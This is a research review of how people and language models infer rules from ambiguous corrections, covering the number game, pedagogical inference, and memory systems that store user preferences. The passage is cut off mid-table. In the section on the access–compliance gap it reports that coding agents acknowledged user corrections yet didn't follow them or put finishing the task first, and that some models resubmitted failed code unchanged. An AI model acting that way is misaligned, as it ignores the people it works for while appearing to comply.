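Here r is the rule the teacher wants to convey and d is the example. In this simple form, all rules and all examples start out equally likely. The learner gives more weight to rules that would make the teacher likely to give this example, and the teacher tends to choose examples that would lead the learner to believe the right rule.

Suppose the user's rule is either "no emojis to the boss" or "no emojis in any email". The user can correct an email to the boss or one to a friend, and corrects the one to the boss.

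| What the learner assumes about the user | Chance of choosing the boss email if the user wants no emojis anywhere | Resulting probability of the boss-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects relevant emails at random | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Chooses the email to teach a learner who assumes random corrections | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| Chooses the email to teach the learner in the row above | 1/6 | 0.86 |

The first row shows the effect of the size principle, and the increase after that comes from assuming that the user is teaching deliberately. A user who wanted no emojis anywhere would have done better to correct the email to the friend, because only the wider rule explains that correction. The user corrected the email to the boss instead, which is a reason to doubt the wider rule.

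### The cost of assuming that the teacher showed everything

The same reasoning makes a teacher's silence informative. If someone who knows a device well demonstrates one function and stops, a learner can reasonably conclude there are no others worth knowing about. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this with preschool children and an unfamiliar toy that had several hidden functions. Glessmer (2015), in *Can there be "too much" instruction?*, writes that the 85 children saw the toy in one of four ways. In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, demonstrated one function and added, "This is how my toy works!"

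Children who got this lesson played with the toy for less time than the others and discovered fewer of its functions. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that teaching makes learning efficient but makes children less likely to discover anything new. The children reasoned soundly but were misled because the experimenter hadn't shown them everything the toy could do.

A user's correction may also leave out part of what they want. If a user who wants formal emails corrects only an emoji, a model that treats the correction as a complete lesson will conclude that slang is fine, even if no draft has contained any. The model undergeneralises because it trusts its teacher too much to have covered everything.

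The effect depends on how the adult teaches. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites earlier work in which a teacher's open-ended questions passed on knowledge without reducing exploration. Wording also affects how closely children copy. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research in which children were more likely to copy unnecessary steps after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it". The first phrase presents the steps as a convention, which gives children a reason to copy all of them.

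### Teachers who aren't choosing their examples

Many people correct mistakes as they come up, such as errors in that day's emails, rather than choosing examples to teach with. A learner that looks for a lesson in which emails were corrected will infer one that the person didn't intend.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) takes the optimistic view that robots could join in the cooperative teaching that lets people learn quickly from one another. Milli and Dragan ask what happens if the robot is wrong about its teacher. They call a teacher literal if the person simply does what they want done, and pedagogic if the person acts to inform the learner. A learner is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of teacher it assumes it has, and either kind of learner can be wrong.

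They prove that one mismatch is never better than the other. If U is the payoff that teacher and learner share, with the teacher named first, then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best possible response to a pedagogic teacher, so replacing it with a literal learner can't help.
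2. A pedagogic teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal teacher would, because informing that learner is what the pedagogic teacher is trying to do.
3. The literal learner is the best possible response to a literal teacher, so replacing it with a pedagogic learner can't help.

A learner that sees deliberate teaching where there is none therefore has the worst payoff of the four, or ties for it.

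The best assumption for a learner depends on how common each kind of teacher is, as well as on the ranking. If assuming a pedagogic teacher gains 5 points when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, it raises the average score only when more than two thirds of teachers are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan then tested the learners on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose people points, so the learners had eight possible sets of values to choose from. Some participants earned points only for themselves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that this person's points would add to their own bonus.

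As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with literal teachers than the literal learner did with pedagogic ones. The other main result, which the theorem doesn't predict, is that the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model better described 89.7% of those outside it. In simulations, a mixture like this lowered the pedagogic learner's accuracy to 90%. That would still have left it ahead of the literal learner, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too. Using a model that better predicted people's routes didn't help either, because a model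 can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring the goal behind it.

The cautious reading was therefore safer for this task. That result applies to a learner with one fixed theory of its teacher, but a learner can instead infer the teacher's approach. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) describe a listener that jointly infers what a speaker values and how far ahead the speaker is thinking. A speaker concerned with the next action tends to give an instruction, such as "take out that smiley". One who expects the listener to work alone for a long time tends to describe what matters, as in "my boss likes formal emails". They report that this joint inference reduces the risk of misreading the speaker.

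### What 104 pairs of people did

People use all these kinds of feedback when they can write whatever they like. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 104 pairs of people played ten rounds of a game. One person, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. The other, the teacher, could see the values and could send chat messages after each eight-second turn.

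A classifier sorted the 1,040 resulting messages by type:

- Evaluative feedback, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds. It judges what the learner did, as a verdict does.
- Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%. It is close to a stated rule.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in 6%. Like an edit, it shows what the learner should have done.

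Some rounds contained more than one type. Imperatives were probably rare because it is hard to spell out a whole route in a message, so the percentages wouldn't apply to email, where rewriting a sentence is easy. The order in which teachers used the types is more likely to apply elsewhere. They began mostly with descriptions and moved towards simple praise as the learners improved, then returned to descriptions when learners did badly on the sixth level. Later praise, such as "good job", could be short because the teachers had already explained what counted as good.

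Not every pair succeeded. Some learners ignored the messages, and their teachers wrote back in frustration. Some teachers hadn't understood the game or sent messages unrelated to it. On average, the human learners earned 44.3% of the highest possible score, and they had the advantage of seeing their own score after each round.

The researchers then paired new human teachers with three software learners. One used only what the messages explicitly said and scored 34.7%. Another also assumed that mentioning a shape without judging it was a recommendation, and that anything the teacher left out didn't matter. It scored 42.8%. The children with the toy had made a similar assumption about omissions. The assumption helped here because the teachers wanted the learners to score well and generally mentioned the features that mattered.

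### What the human advantage rests on

People who learn from each other often share a goal. In the game, a better score for the learner also meant a larger bonus for the teacher, so it made sense to read each message as help. Tomasello (2005) argues in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that recognising what others intend is not enough for this kind of learning. Some other primates understand more about intentional action than researchers once thought, but they don't engage with others socially and culturally as human children do.

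Shared cultural assumptions also help people interpret a correction, because they rule out many possible lessons before the teacher says anything. A language model can learn many of those assumptions from text, but an employee has also watched their own boss react to other people's emails.

People can also ask what a correction means. A question like "Do you mean all emojis, or just that one?" may settle in a few seconds what several more corrections would leave open. Even if the learner doesn't ask, the teacher can see what the learner does next and respond to it. Sumers and colleagues tested their software learners both in live games and with messages replayed from the earlier human games. There was no significant difference overall, but the live learners improved more from round to round. Their teachers were responding to mistakes these learners had just made, while the replayed messages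 had been written in response to someone else's mistakes.

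## How language models generalise from a few ambiguous examples

Researchers test how language models interpret limited evidence by giving them examples that fit several rules, then asking about cases where those rules give different answers. The model's responses show which rule it followed. Most of these tests use numbers or labelled sentences instead of corrections, but a model faces the same problem when a user has deleted three emojis from emails to their boss.

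### The number game

In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that fit an unknown rule and judges whether other numbers from 1 to 100 fit it too. After one example, such as 15, people usually think that numbers near 15 and multiples of 5 might also fit.

Bazigaran and Sohn compared people with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The human data came from an earlier study with 255 sets of one to four examples. For each set, the researchers asked o1-mini about all 100 numbers ten times. Given one example, the model mostly accepted only that number. Given 15 and 70, people and the model both found a rule that covered the two numbers. Given 3 and 10, people's support for other numbers fell gradually with distance from the examples, but the model's answers showed no such gradient.

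Bazigaran and Sohn compared each set of answers with the predictions of the Bayesian model with the adjustable prior. This model applies the size principle and then averages over every rule and range that fits, weighting each by its posterior probability. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. They then changed or removed parts of the model and measured again.

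| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Prior and noise level fitted to each | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule or range | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the one with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The standard version was much closer to people than to o1-mini. The difference was greatest with a single example. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people's were.

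The version that uses only likelihood came closest to o1-mini, and it would fail on single examples in the same way. It picks the rule that makes the examples most probable, however odd that rule is. After 15, it picks the range containing only 15, which gives the example a probability of 1, whereas "multiples of 5" gives it 1/20. After 15 and 70, the smallest range that fits contains 56 numbers, but there are only 20 multiples of 5, so the learner picks "multiples of 5" and begins to generalise.

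Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relied on likelihood and neglected the prior. A sensible prior should prevent this kind of memorising. People showed the opposite pattern. Removing the size principle from the Bayesian model hardly changed how well it fit their answers, but the fit became much worse when the model used one rule instead of averaging over several.

The diagnosis is plausible but not certain. A divergence of 0.42 is still large, and a model that answered "no" whenever it was unsure would give much the same results after one example.

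### Noticing a suspicious coincidence

If a list of cities begins with Austin, Dallas and Houston, most people suspect that it is a list of Texan cities. All three are also American cities, but the size principle favours the narrower category because three cities chosen at random from the whole country would be unlikely to all be in Texas.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether five models increasingly favour the smallest category that fits as they see more examples. They used 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities that each fitted at least two categories, and compared a model's yes and no answers with every category that fitted the examples. They measured how often the smallest category was the best match and how closely the answers matched it. Both measures should rise as the examples accumulate, as they did for people playing the number game.

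When the researchers simply asked the question, most models did no better than answering at random or always saying yes. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, said yes to 85% of the numbers, while people said yes to 24%. After seeing the examples 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favoured numbers ending in 3 over odd numbers in general, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not.

Two changes to the prompt helped. One added two worked answers, each giving a yes or no followed by the rule behind it. The other listed the properties of every number involved, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With the list, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's in the number game, although the list added little new information, since GPT-4o could already identify such properties almost perfectly when asked about them directly. The weaker models gained less consistently. Llama-3-8B and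 Mistral-7B improved substantially on cities but less on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

The researchers chose which properties to list, so the models had less to work out themselves. A user who could list the candidate rules behind a correction could usually just state the right one. The worked answers are more encouraging because GPT-4o improved similarly with them, even though they didn't describe the numbers in the question. A model that reasons at length might consider several rules without such help, but o1-mini's trouble with single examples shows that this isn't guaranteed.

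The two studies also found opposite errors, with o1-mini accepting too few numbers and Llama-3-8B too many. If the models treated corrections the same way, o1-mini would undergeneralise from them and Llama-3-8B would overgeneralise. Bazigaran and Sohn saw a similar contrast among the models they tried, where DeepSeek-V3 rarely went beyond the examples and Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly everything. These results therefore don't support the claim that language models in general interpret examples too narrowly, or that they interpret them too broadly.

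### When two features fit equally well

The number game allows dozens of rules. Two earlier studies allowed only two rules, which made it easier to see which one a model followed and what could change that.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built AmbiBench, a benchmark of sentences that each have two features a label could refer to. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so a label of X could refer to either. The benchmark has six such features in three pairs. People and models saw up to twenty sentences and predicted each label before learning the answer. If the two features vary independently, the first sentence can't show which one determines the label, and each later sentence has an even chance of doing so. After five sentences, the right feature is still in doubt only one time in sixteen.

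The best model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. It did better than the human participants, although some of them may have tired or lost concentration over twenty sentences. Every model fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until only one feature fits and makes no mistakes after that. Large models without feedback training and small models with it did much worse.

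In another test, people and models saw one example of each label, with instructions that didn't mention the feature that determined the label. People had to guess the feature, and they scored about 50% on most tasks. But they scored 100% when the feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, apparently because a "not" seemed the obvious thing to look for. The models did not favour negation in this way. A person correcting a model could easily rely on a similar assumption without noticing.

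Tamkin and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model handles ambiguity. They fine-tuned davinci, a GPT-3 model without feedback training, on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 when the training prompts contained two competing features, so that it had to work out which one mattered. It didn't improve at all when only one feature varied.

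*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examines which feature a model follows when the examples fit more than one. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two readings give different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews.

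Both GPT-3 models in the study generally relied on sentiment rather than topic, length, punctuation or particular words. On tasks about pairs of sentences, davinci tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions, relied on meaning. Neither model showed a clear preference when identifying toxic comments.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature, such as length instead of sentiment. They used four methods:

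- They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long".
- They added an instruction that named the feature.
- They explained each example's label in a sentence.
- They replaced half the examples with ones whose labels only the intended feature could explain.

The table shows how often each model then followed the alternative feature, averaged over all the tasks. A figure of 50% means no preference.

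| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation of each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples unambiguous | 65.5% | 51.6% |

A learner choosing between the two features would need only one unambiguous example to be certain which was intended. Eight examples only brought text-davinci-002, on average, to no preference between them. The methods worked best when the model already favoured the intended feature or had no strong preference. On one task, no method did much to make it use the number of shared words, and it did so slightly less often when instructed to.

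A strong prior can therefore hold out even against clear evidence that a user wants something unusual.

### What newer models do

The tests of suspicious coincidences and both studies of paired features used models released between 2020 and 2024, and no one seems to have published repeats of them on 2026 models. The number game has been partly rechecked.

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 258 psychology experiments to 50 models, the newest from April 2026, and compared their answers with those of the original participants. The experiments included the number game, with the same data that Bazigaran and Sohn used. In one case, people and models saw the examples 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of the 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

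The size principle doesn't explain the models' answer. The examples fit the 50 odd numbers up to 100, but they also fit the range from 15 to 39, which contains only 25 numbers. Three examples therefore favour the range by 8 to 1, before any prior is applied. Since 41 is outside that range, a learner that used only likelihood would have said no. The models seem instead to strongly prefer mathematical rules, as Bazigaran and Sohn had also found with o1-mini. When they adjusted the prior in their full Bayesian model, the best fit gave rules 90% of the weight for people and 100% for o1-mini.

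This is one question, and the researchers picked it from the cases where the strongest models differed most from people. They give no separate score for the number game as a whole. The recheck shows that some 2026 models still settle on one neat rule, but not how common this is or whether those models still fail to generalise from a single example.

Across all the text experiments, the best model's average answers had an R² of 0.59 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Two halves of the human participants agreed with each other at 0.93, after correcting for the smaller size of each half. The models' answers also varied less between runs than people's answers varied between people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus about 10%.

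A model that generalises from a few examples differently from most people isn't always wrong. Nobody can prove, for instance, that 41 doesn't belong with 15, 39 and 35. The difference still matters for corrections, because the user has a particular rule in mind and such a model will often miss it.

### Whether models consider why they received an example

People draw different conclusions from an example a teacher chose than from one they came across by accident. Research on language models has mostly tested whether the models discount information from someone who may have a reason to mislead, which is a related ability.

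In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a game in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contains. One player sees easy images and the other sees hard ones with the same answers. The player with the hard images makes a first guess, then sees a number from the other player and can revise the guess. The number is either deliberate advice or the other player's real answer, which the game presents as "spied".

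GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both shifted their answers less towards advice than towards spied answers. This is sensible because a rival can give bad advice but has no reason to falsify a private answer. The models also shifted more when the two players shared a reward than when they competed. People showed the same tendencies, but their average shift was only slightly smaller for advice (34%) than for spied answers (37%). Reasoning step by step made the models more easily influenced than people, with shifts of more than 60% in three of the four conditions.

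The models were much less reliable at judging a speaker's motives in realistic material. In simple scenarios where someone recommended a product, the models without built-in reasoning took account of the speaker's incentives and relationship to the listener much as people did. But their judgements of 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos had a correlation of less than 0.2 with those of a rational model. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements closer to the rational model's.

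In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to teaching. The model translated a difficult sentence and then saw either a teacher's deliberate correction or a translation the teacher revealed by accident. Even when teacher and student shared a goal, GPT-4o's confidence in its translation shifted by 0.28 after a correction and by 0.41 after an accidental glimpse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

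This caution would be a weakness for most corrections, though Chen and colleagues treat it as a strength. A user who corrects a draft normally wants the model to do well and knows what they want, so a deliberate correction should count for at least as much as an accidental one. The evidence is also weak, partly because both models date from 2024. In a separate tutoring task, the correlations between the reasoning models and a rational model ran from 0.33 to 0.72, almost exactly the range that Wu, Liu and colleagues had reported for product recommendations. Such a close match between different tasks is surprising and a reason to want an independent replication.

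These experiments show that models can respond to how information reached them, but not that models learn more from an example because a helpful person chose it. None of the studies tested this directly by presenting the same examples once as a teacher's selection and once as a random draw, then checking whether the model inferred a narrower rule from the selection.

### Models in the role of teacher

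To teach well, a model must work out what the learner doesn't know, and learning well depends partly on making similar inferences about the teacher. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how models infer what a learner is missing, using a route-finding task. A simulated learner moves down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one. It takes the best route it knows, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one connection.

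A simple teacher would point out a connection between two points with large rewards. An ideal one would first ask what the learner's route implies about its knowledge. If the learner passed up a large reward, it probably didn't know how to get there. The value of revealing connection x is then

U(x) = Σ P(T | route) × [V(T + x) − V(T)]

T is a set of connections that the learner might know, and P(T | route) is its probability given the route the learner took. V(T) is the best score the learner can reach with those connections, and V(T + x) is the best score once it also knows x. The sum is over all possible sets.

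Harootonian and colleagues fitted several strategies to the models' choices, and this ideal strategy best described most of the models. One group of people reasoned about the learner and another relied on simpler cues. Most models performed like the better group, though some, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more mixed. The test includes models from 2025, so it is more current than the studies of advice and spied answers.

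To help the models teach, the researchers first had them mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The same step had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The models marked sensible connections but did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. A model can therefore give a reasonable account of what someone doesn't know without using it to improve its next decision.

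Success at this task is encouraging but doesn't establish how a model would handle a correction. The instructions stated that the learner was doing its best and lacked only knowledge, and they gave the value of every point. When a user corrects a model by deleting an emoji, the model gets none of this information.

### From rules to goals

In the number game and the studies of paired features, the task is to infer a category. A player can recognise that the numbers all end in 3 without asking why anyone would want such numbers, because there is no reason to find. A perfect score would show that a model could find "no emojis in emails to the boss" among the rules that fit the examples, but not that it had connected the rule with looking professional.

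Testing whether a model can infer goals requires behaviour that has a reason behind it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues) uses two games from cognitive science in which motives such as greed or a dislike of risk help explain what players do. It examines how well models predict the players' actions and whether they can apply what they have learned about a player's motives more widely. An equivalent test for corrections would be whether a model can predict which drafts a user will change next, including drafts that contain no emojis.

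In another case from *CogGym*, a man says that his new laptop cost $51. People suspected that the figure was not exact and gave $51 only about a 19% probability, spreading the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. GPT-5.2 gave the literal price about 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 100%.

In the other case, pirates walk straight to where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People concluded that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, giving this an average rating of 82 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. The researchers again chose these cases because the disagreement was so large. Some of the gap may come from models misreading the picture, since GPT-5.2 described the pirates as making a detour to fetch the map. In the runs where Gemini described the scene correctly, it gave ratings of 80 to 85, close to the human average.

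## Corrections given in conversation or stored in memory

Even a model that interprets a correction well may not change its later work. Unless someone trains the model further, three things have to happen:

1. The model, or the memory system around it, notices that the user has corrected something.
2. It keeps the correction with the right scope.
3. The model acts on the correction when a relevant case comes up.

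A correction works only if every step succeeds, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step. If a system detects 90% of a user's corrections, correctly scopes and stores 80% of those, and follows 70% of the stored ones, about half of the corrections (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50) have the effect the user wanted.

### Noticing a correction and what it asks for

People often make corrections in passing. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, give the example of a user who says, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts." The user probably wants the symbol in every report, even though the remark sounds like an afterthought about one. Their memory system searches for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model to judge messages that these keywords don't settle.

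*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, reports that the feedback is often too vague to act on. When a conversation went badly, some participants started a new one, abandoning any corrections they had already made.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the details in feedback matter when a model revises a single answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good answers to difficult questions, for example by naming the wrong code library. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers after receiving different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the models removed the error.

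| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare "wrong" gave about a third of the benefit of the full fix. It would probably help less with matters of taste, because a careful model can find a planted error by rechecking the answer, but it can't tell from rereading an email to the boss that the smiley face is the problem.

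Specific corrections help a model more than just another try. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal logic. Some received specific feedback on their mistakes, while others were told only that the translation was wrong and to try again. Both groups could make further attempts, but accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with specific feedback, depending on the model.

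Models can also ignore a specific correction or fix one thing and break another. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of feedback, found that some resubmitted failed code unchanged. DeepSeek and Qwen models seemed particularly likely to do this. Many revisions addressed every point of the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

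### Keeping a correction with its scope

Some training methods spell out a correction's scope with additional examples. A memory system has to put the scope into the note it saves. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe a system that does this for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks with the help of other software. It distinguishes several kinds of message:

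| What the user writes | What the system keeps |
|---|---|
| "Refactor this file" | Nothing, because this is an ordinary request |
| "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Nothing lasting, because the limit applies to the current task |
| "In this project, do not add new dependencies" | A rule for this project |
| "Be detailed this time" | The existing preference for short answers, unchanged |
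| "From now on, be more detailed" | A new preference that replaces the old one |

If the system can't work out a correction's scope, it doesn't create a rule. This protects the user from overgeneralisation but makes undergeneralisation more likely. A user who writes only "no emojis" under a draft to their boss might have to repeat the correction next week.

Other memory systems save what a user said but lose the limits the user put on it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines what two personal agents stored after conversations that included proposals, revisions and restrictions. When a proposal had a restricted scope, OpenJarvis preserved the restriction in only 4% to 11% of cases. After a user revised a value, Hermes kept the outdated one in 27% to 47% of cases. Of the stored proposals that users had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information.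 Not all of these cases involved corrections, but the same kind of loss would turn "no emojis to my boss" into "the user dislikes emojis".

An edit doesn't state any scope, so the system has to infer one. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed an early method called CIPHER, which works as follows:

1. After the user edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit.
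2. CIPHER stores the description with a numerical representation of the document the user was working on.
3. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the one or five most similar documents in its history and combines their descriptions if there are several.
4. The model receives the resulting description in its prompt and writes the new draft.

If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. An accepted draft therefore counts as evidence too.

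In the tests, GPT-4 played a user who wanted different styles for five kinds of summary and four kinds of email. Reports to superiors, for instance, had to be structured and respectful, with a professional greeting and closing. CIPHER had to work out from the text which style to use. Over 200 documents, its best versions reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning.

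Two simpler systems learned one preference, without learning which documents it suited, and applied it to all of them. They reduced the editing of emails by 14% and 21%, but summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than with no learning.

Less editing doesn't prove that CIPHER understood the user. On emails, the version that needed the least editing wrote a description that was closer to the right style than to the others only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several of the styles called for short or direct writing, so a description of the wrong style could still improve a draft.

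### Why access is not compliance

A model can have a correction in its prompt, with the right scope, and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. They measured it using material from about two months of one person's work with coding agents. In 32 long transcripts, they found 142 cases in which an agent went against one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks and used the other 123 to build the memories and rules. The task prompts never mentioned the preferences being checked.

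Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had, besides the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

In one complaint, the user said an agent had left debug files behind again. Mem0 saved this as a preference for cleaning up such files before finishing. The rule in the prompt told the agent that, before stopping, it should remove any temporary files it had created. The last version added that the rule applies whenever a task might create files, and that the final workspace is the place to look for them.

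Agents still failed nearly half of the checks with the rules in the prompt. Giving them only the relevant rules made almost no difference, so the number of rules was probably not the main problem. Some agents acknowledged a correction, or repeated it in their plan, but didn't carry it out. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. An agent is particularly likely to miss a rule about cleaning up, because it reads the rule at the start of a long job and needs it at the end. A check at the end finds the leftover files while the agent can still delete them.

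The 70.1% figure comes from changing both the way the rules were written and the checking. A later experiment separates the two effects better. Three models first received corrections from simulated users, then did new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, the models broke at least one preference in 49.8%, 55.5% and 84.7% of rounds when they had the relevant rules as text. With checks and requests for revision, these figures fell to 34.7%, 39.2% and 68.8%. On travel-planning tasks, text alone reduced violations to between 14% and 17%, and checking reduced them by at most another 2.7 points.

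A check has to include the user's rule, because models often miss the faults they needed a person to point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a revision that had fixed a planted error and one that had not, without showing it the feedback. It chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could have corrected the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. A model told only to "check your work" would therefore miss some of the faults that matter most to the user.

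The diagnostic covers one person's preferences, so its percentages may not hold for others. Even with the full system, Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference in more than two thirds of ClawArena rounds. The corrections in ClawArena came from simulated users, who are probably more consistent than real ones.

### Applying a correction to a new case

Vahdat and Vaezipoor test transfer more directly with DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios about financial analysis and customer support. The agent receives corrections while working on one company, Acme, and then gets a request about another, Beta. To pass, it must apply the correction to Beta where appropriate, not just repeat what the user said about Acme.

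They compared several memory systems. The simplest cuts old conversations into pieces, retrieves those most similar to the new request and adds them to the prompt. The most elaborate one, Forge, works in these stages:

1. It groups corrections of the same behaviour, so that the latest version counts.
2. A language model rewrites them as a command and keeps conditions such as "for enterprise clients".
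3. Forge links each command to the point in the work at which it would have prevented the mistake.
4. In a later task, Forge gives the agent commands about formatting at the start, and most others when the work reaches a similar point.

| What the scenarios test | Scenarios | No memory | Plain retrieval | Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of learning | 71 | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| Applying a correction only when its condition holds | 12 | 8% | 53% | 95% |
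| Keeping to the right scope | 8 | 50% | 65% | 96% |
| Handling exceptions | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The rows on scope and exceptions can't be read like the overall score, because an agent with no memory can pass some of these scenarios, where the right response is to leave its behaviour unchanged. Plain retrieval scored only 15 points higher than that agent on scope and no higher on exceptions. One scenario tests whether the agent applies a correction where it doesn't belong. The agent always passed it without memory, but scored 40% with plain retrieval and 0% with three more advanced systems. Forge scored 100%, but three scenarios are too few to show that it handles exceptions reliably.

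Plain retrieval is especially likely to miss corrections about form. A request for a report on Beta has little in common with a note about putting USD next to amounts, so a search by similarity won't find the note. It would also miss a rule about emoji when the next email is about Thursday's meeting. Forge avoids this problem by giving the agent its formatting rules before the work starts, whatever the request is about.

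Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt isn't enough either. On 54 of the scenarios, an agent that could still read the original corrections scored 69%, and adding Forge's commands raised its score to 90%. Part of the difference comes from scenarios in which the agent had to learn from its own failed actions, where it scored 0% with the conversation alone.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each command, but scores stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tried. They believe a model that knows the reason for a command sometimes judges for itself whether the command is worth following. That is a disadvantage on a test of compliance, but it could be useful when following a rule would not serve its goal, as with the first email to a director. DC-Bench has no category for such cases, so it can't show whether a reason would help there.

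Forge's overall score stayed between 93% and 97% on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the same team built the benchmark, the scoring guides and most of the systems, and adapted two of the competing ones. Forge also differs from plain retrieval in several ways, so it's unclear how much of its 40-point lead comes from writing corrections as commands. Moving from Acme to Beta is also a modest step, because the agent's role and tools stay the same.

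### When a repaired failure helps with the next task

A memory can also contain a whole episode, with the failed attempt, the user's feedback and the version the user finally accepted. It seems obvious that the repaired episode would be more useful than the failed one. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, tested this in three steps:

1. An agent failed a task, and the researchers saved a record of the failure.
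2. The agent then received feedback from a simulated user and tried again, for up to ten rounds, until its work passed. This produced a repaired record of the same episode.
3. An agent started a related task with the failed record, the repaired record or no record at all.

The experiments used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, which simulates office procedures in insurance and consulting, and 100 from APEX, which consists of professional work in banking, law and consulting. The agent's memory of the earlier task was either the full history, a list of procedures and checks drawn from it, or a mixture of general lessons and details. The process that wrote these memories had no access to the next task. In one version of the APEX test, the agent also received the files from the earlier task, while in the other it received only text.

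The table shows how many tasks out of 100 the agent completed successfully, first with the failed record and then with the repaired one.

| Memory | ThinkingBox | APEX, text only | APEX, with files |
|---|---|---|---|
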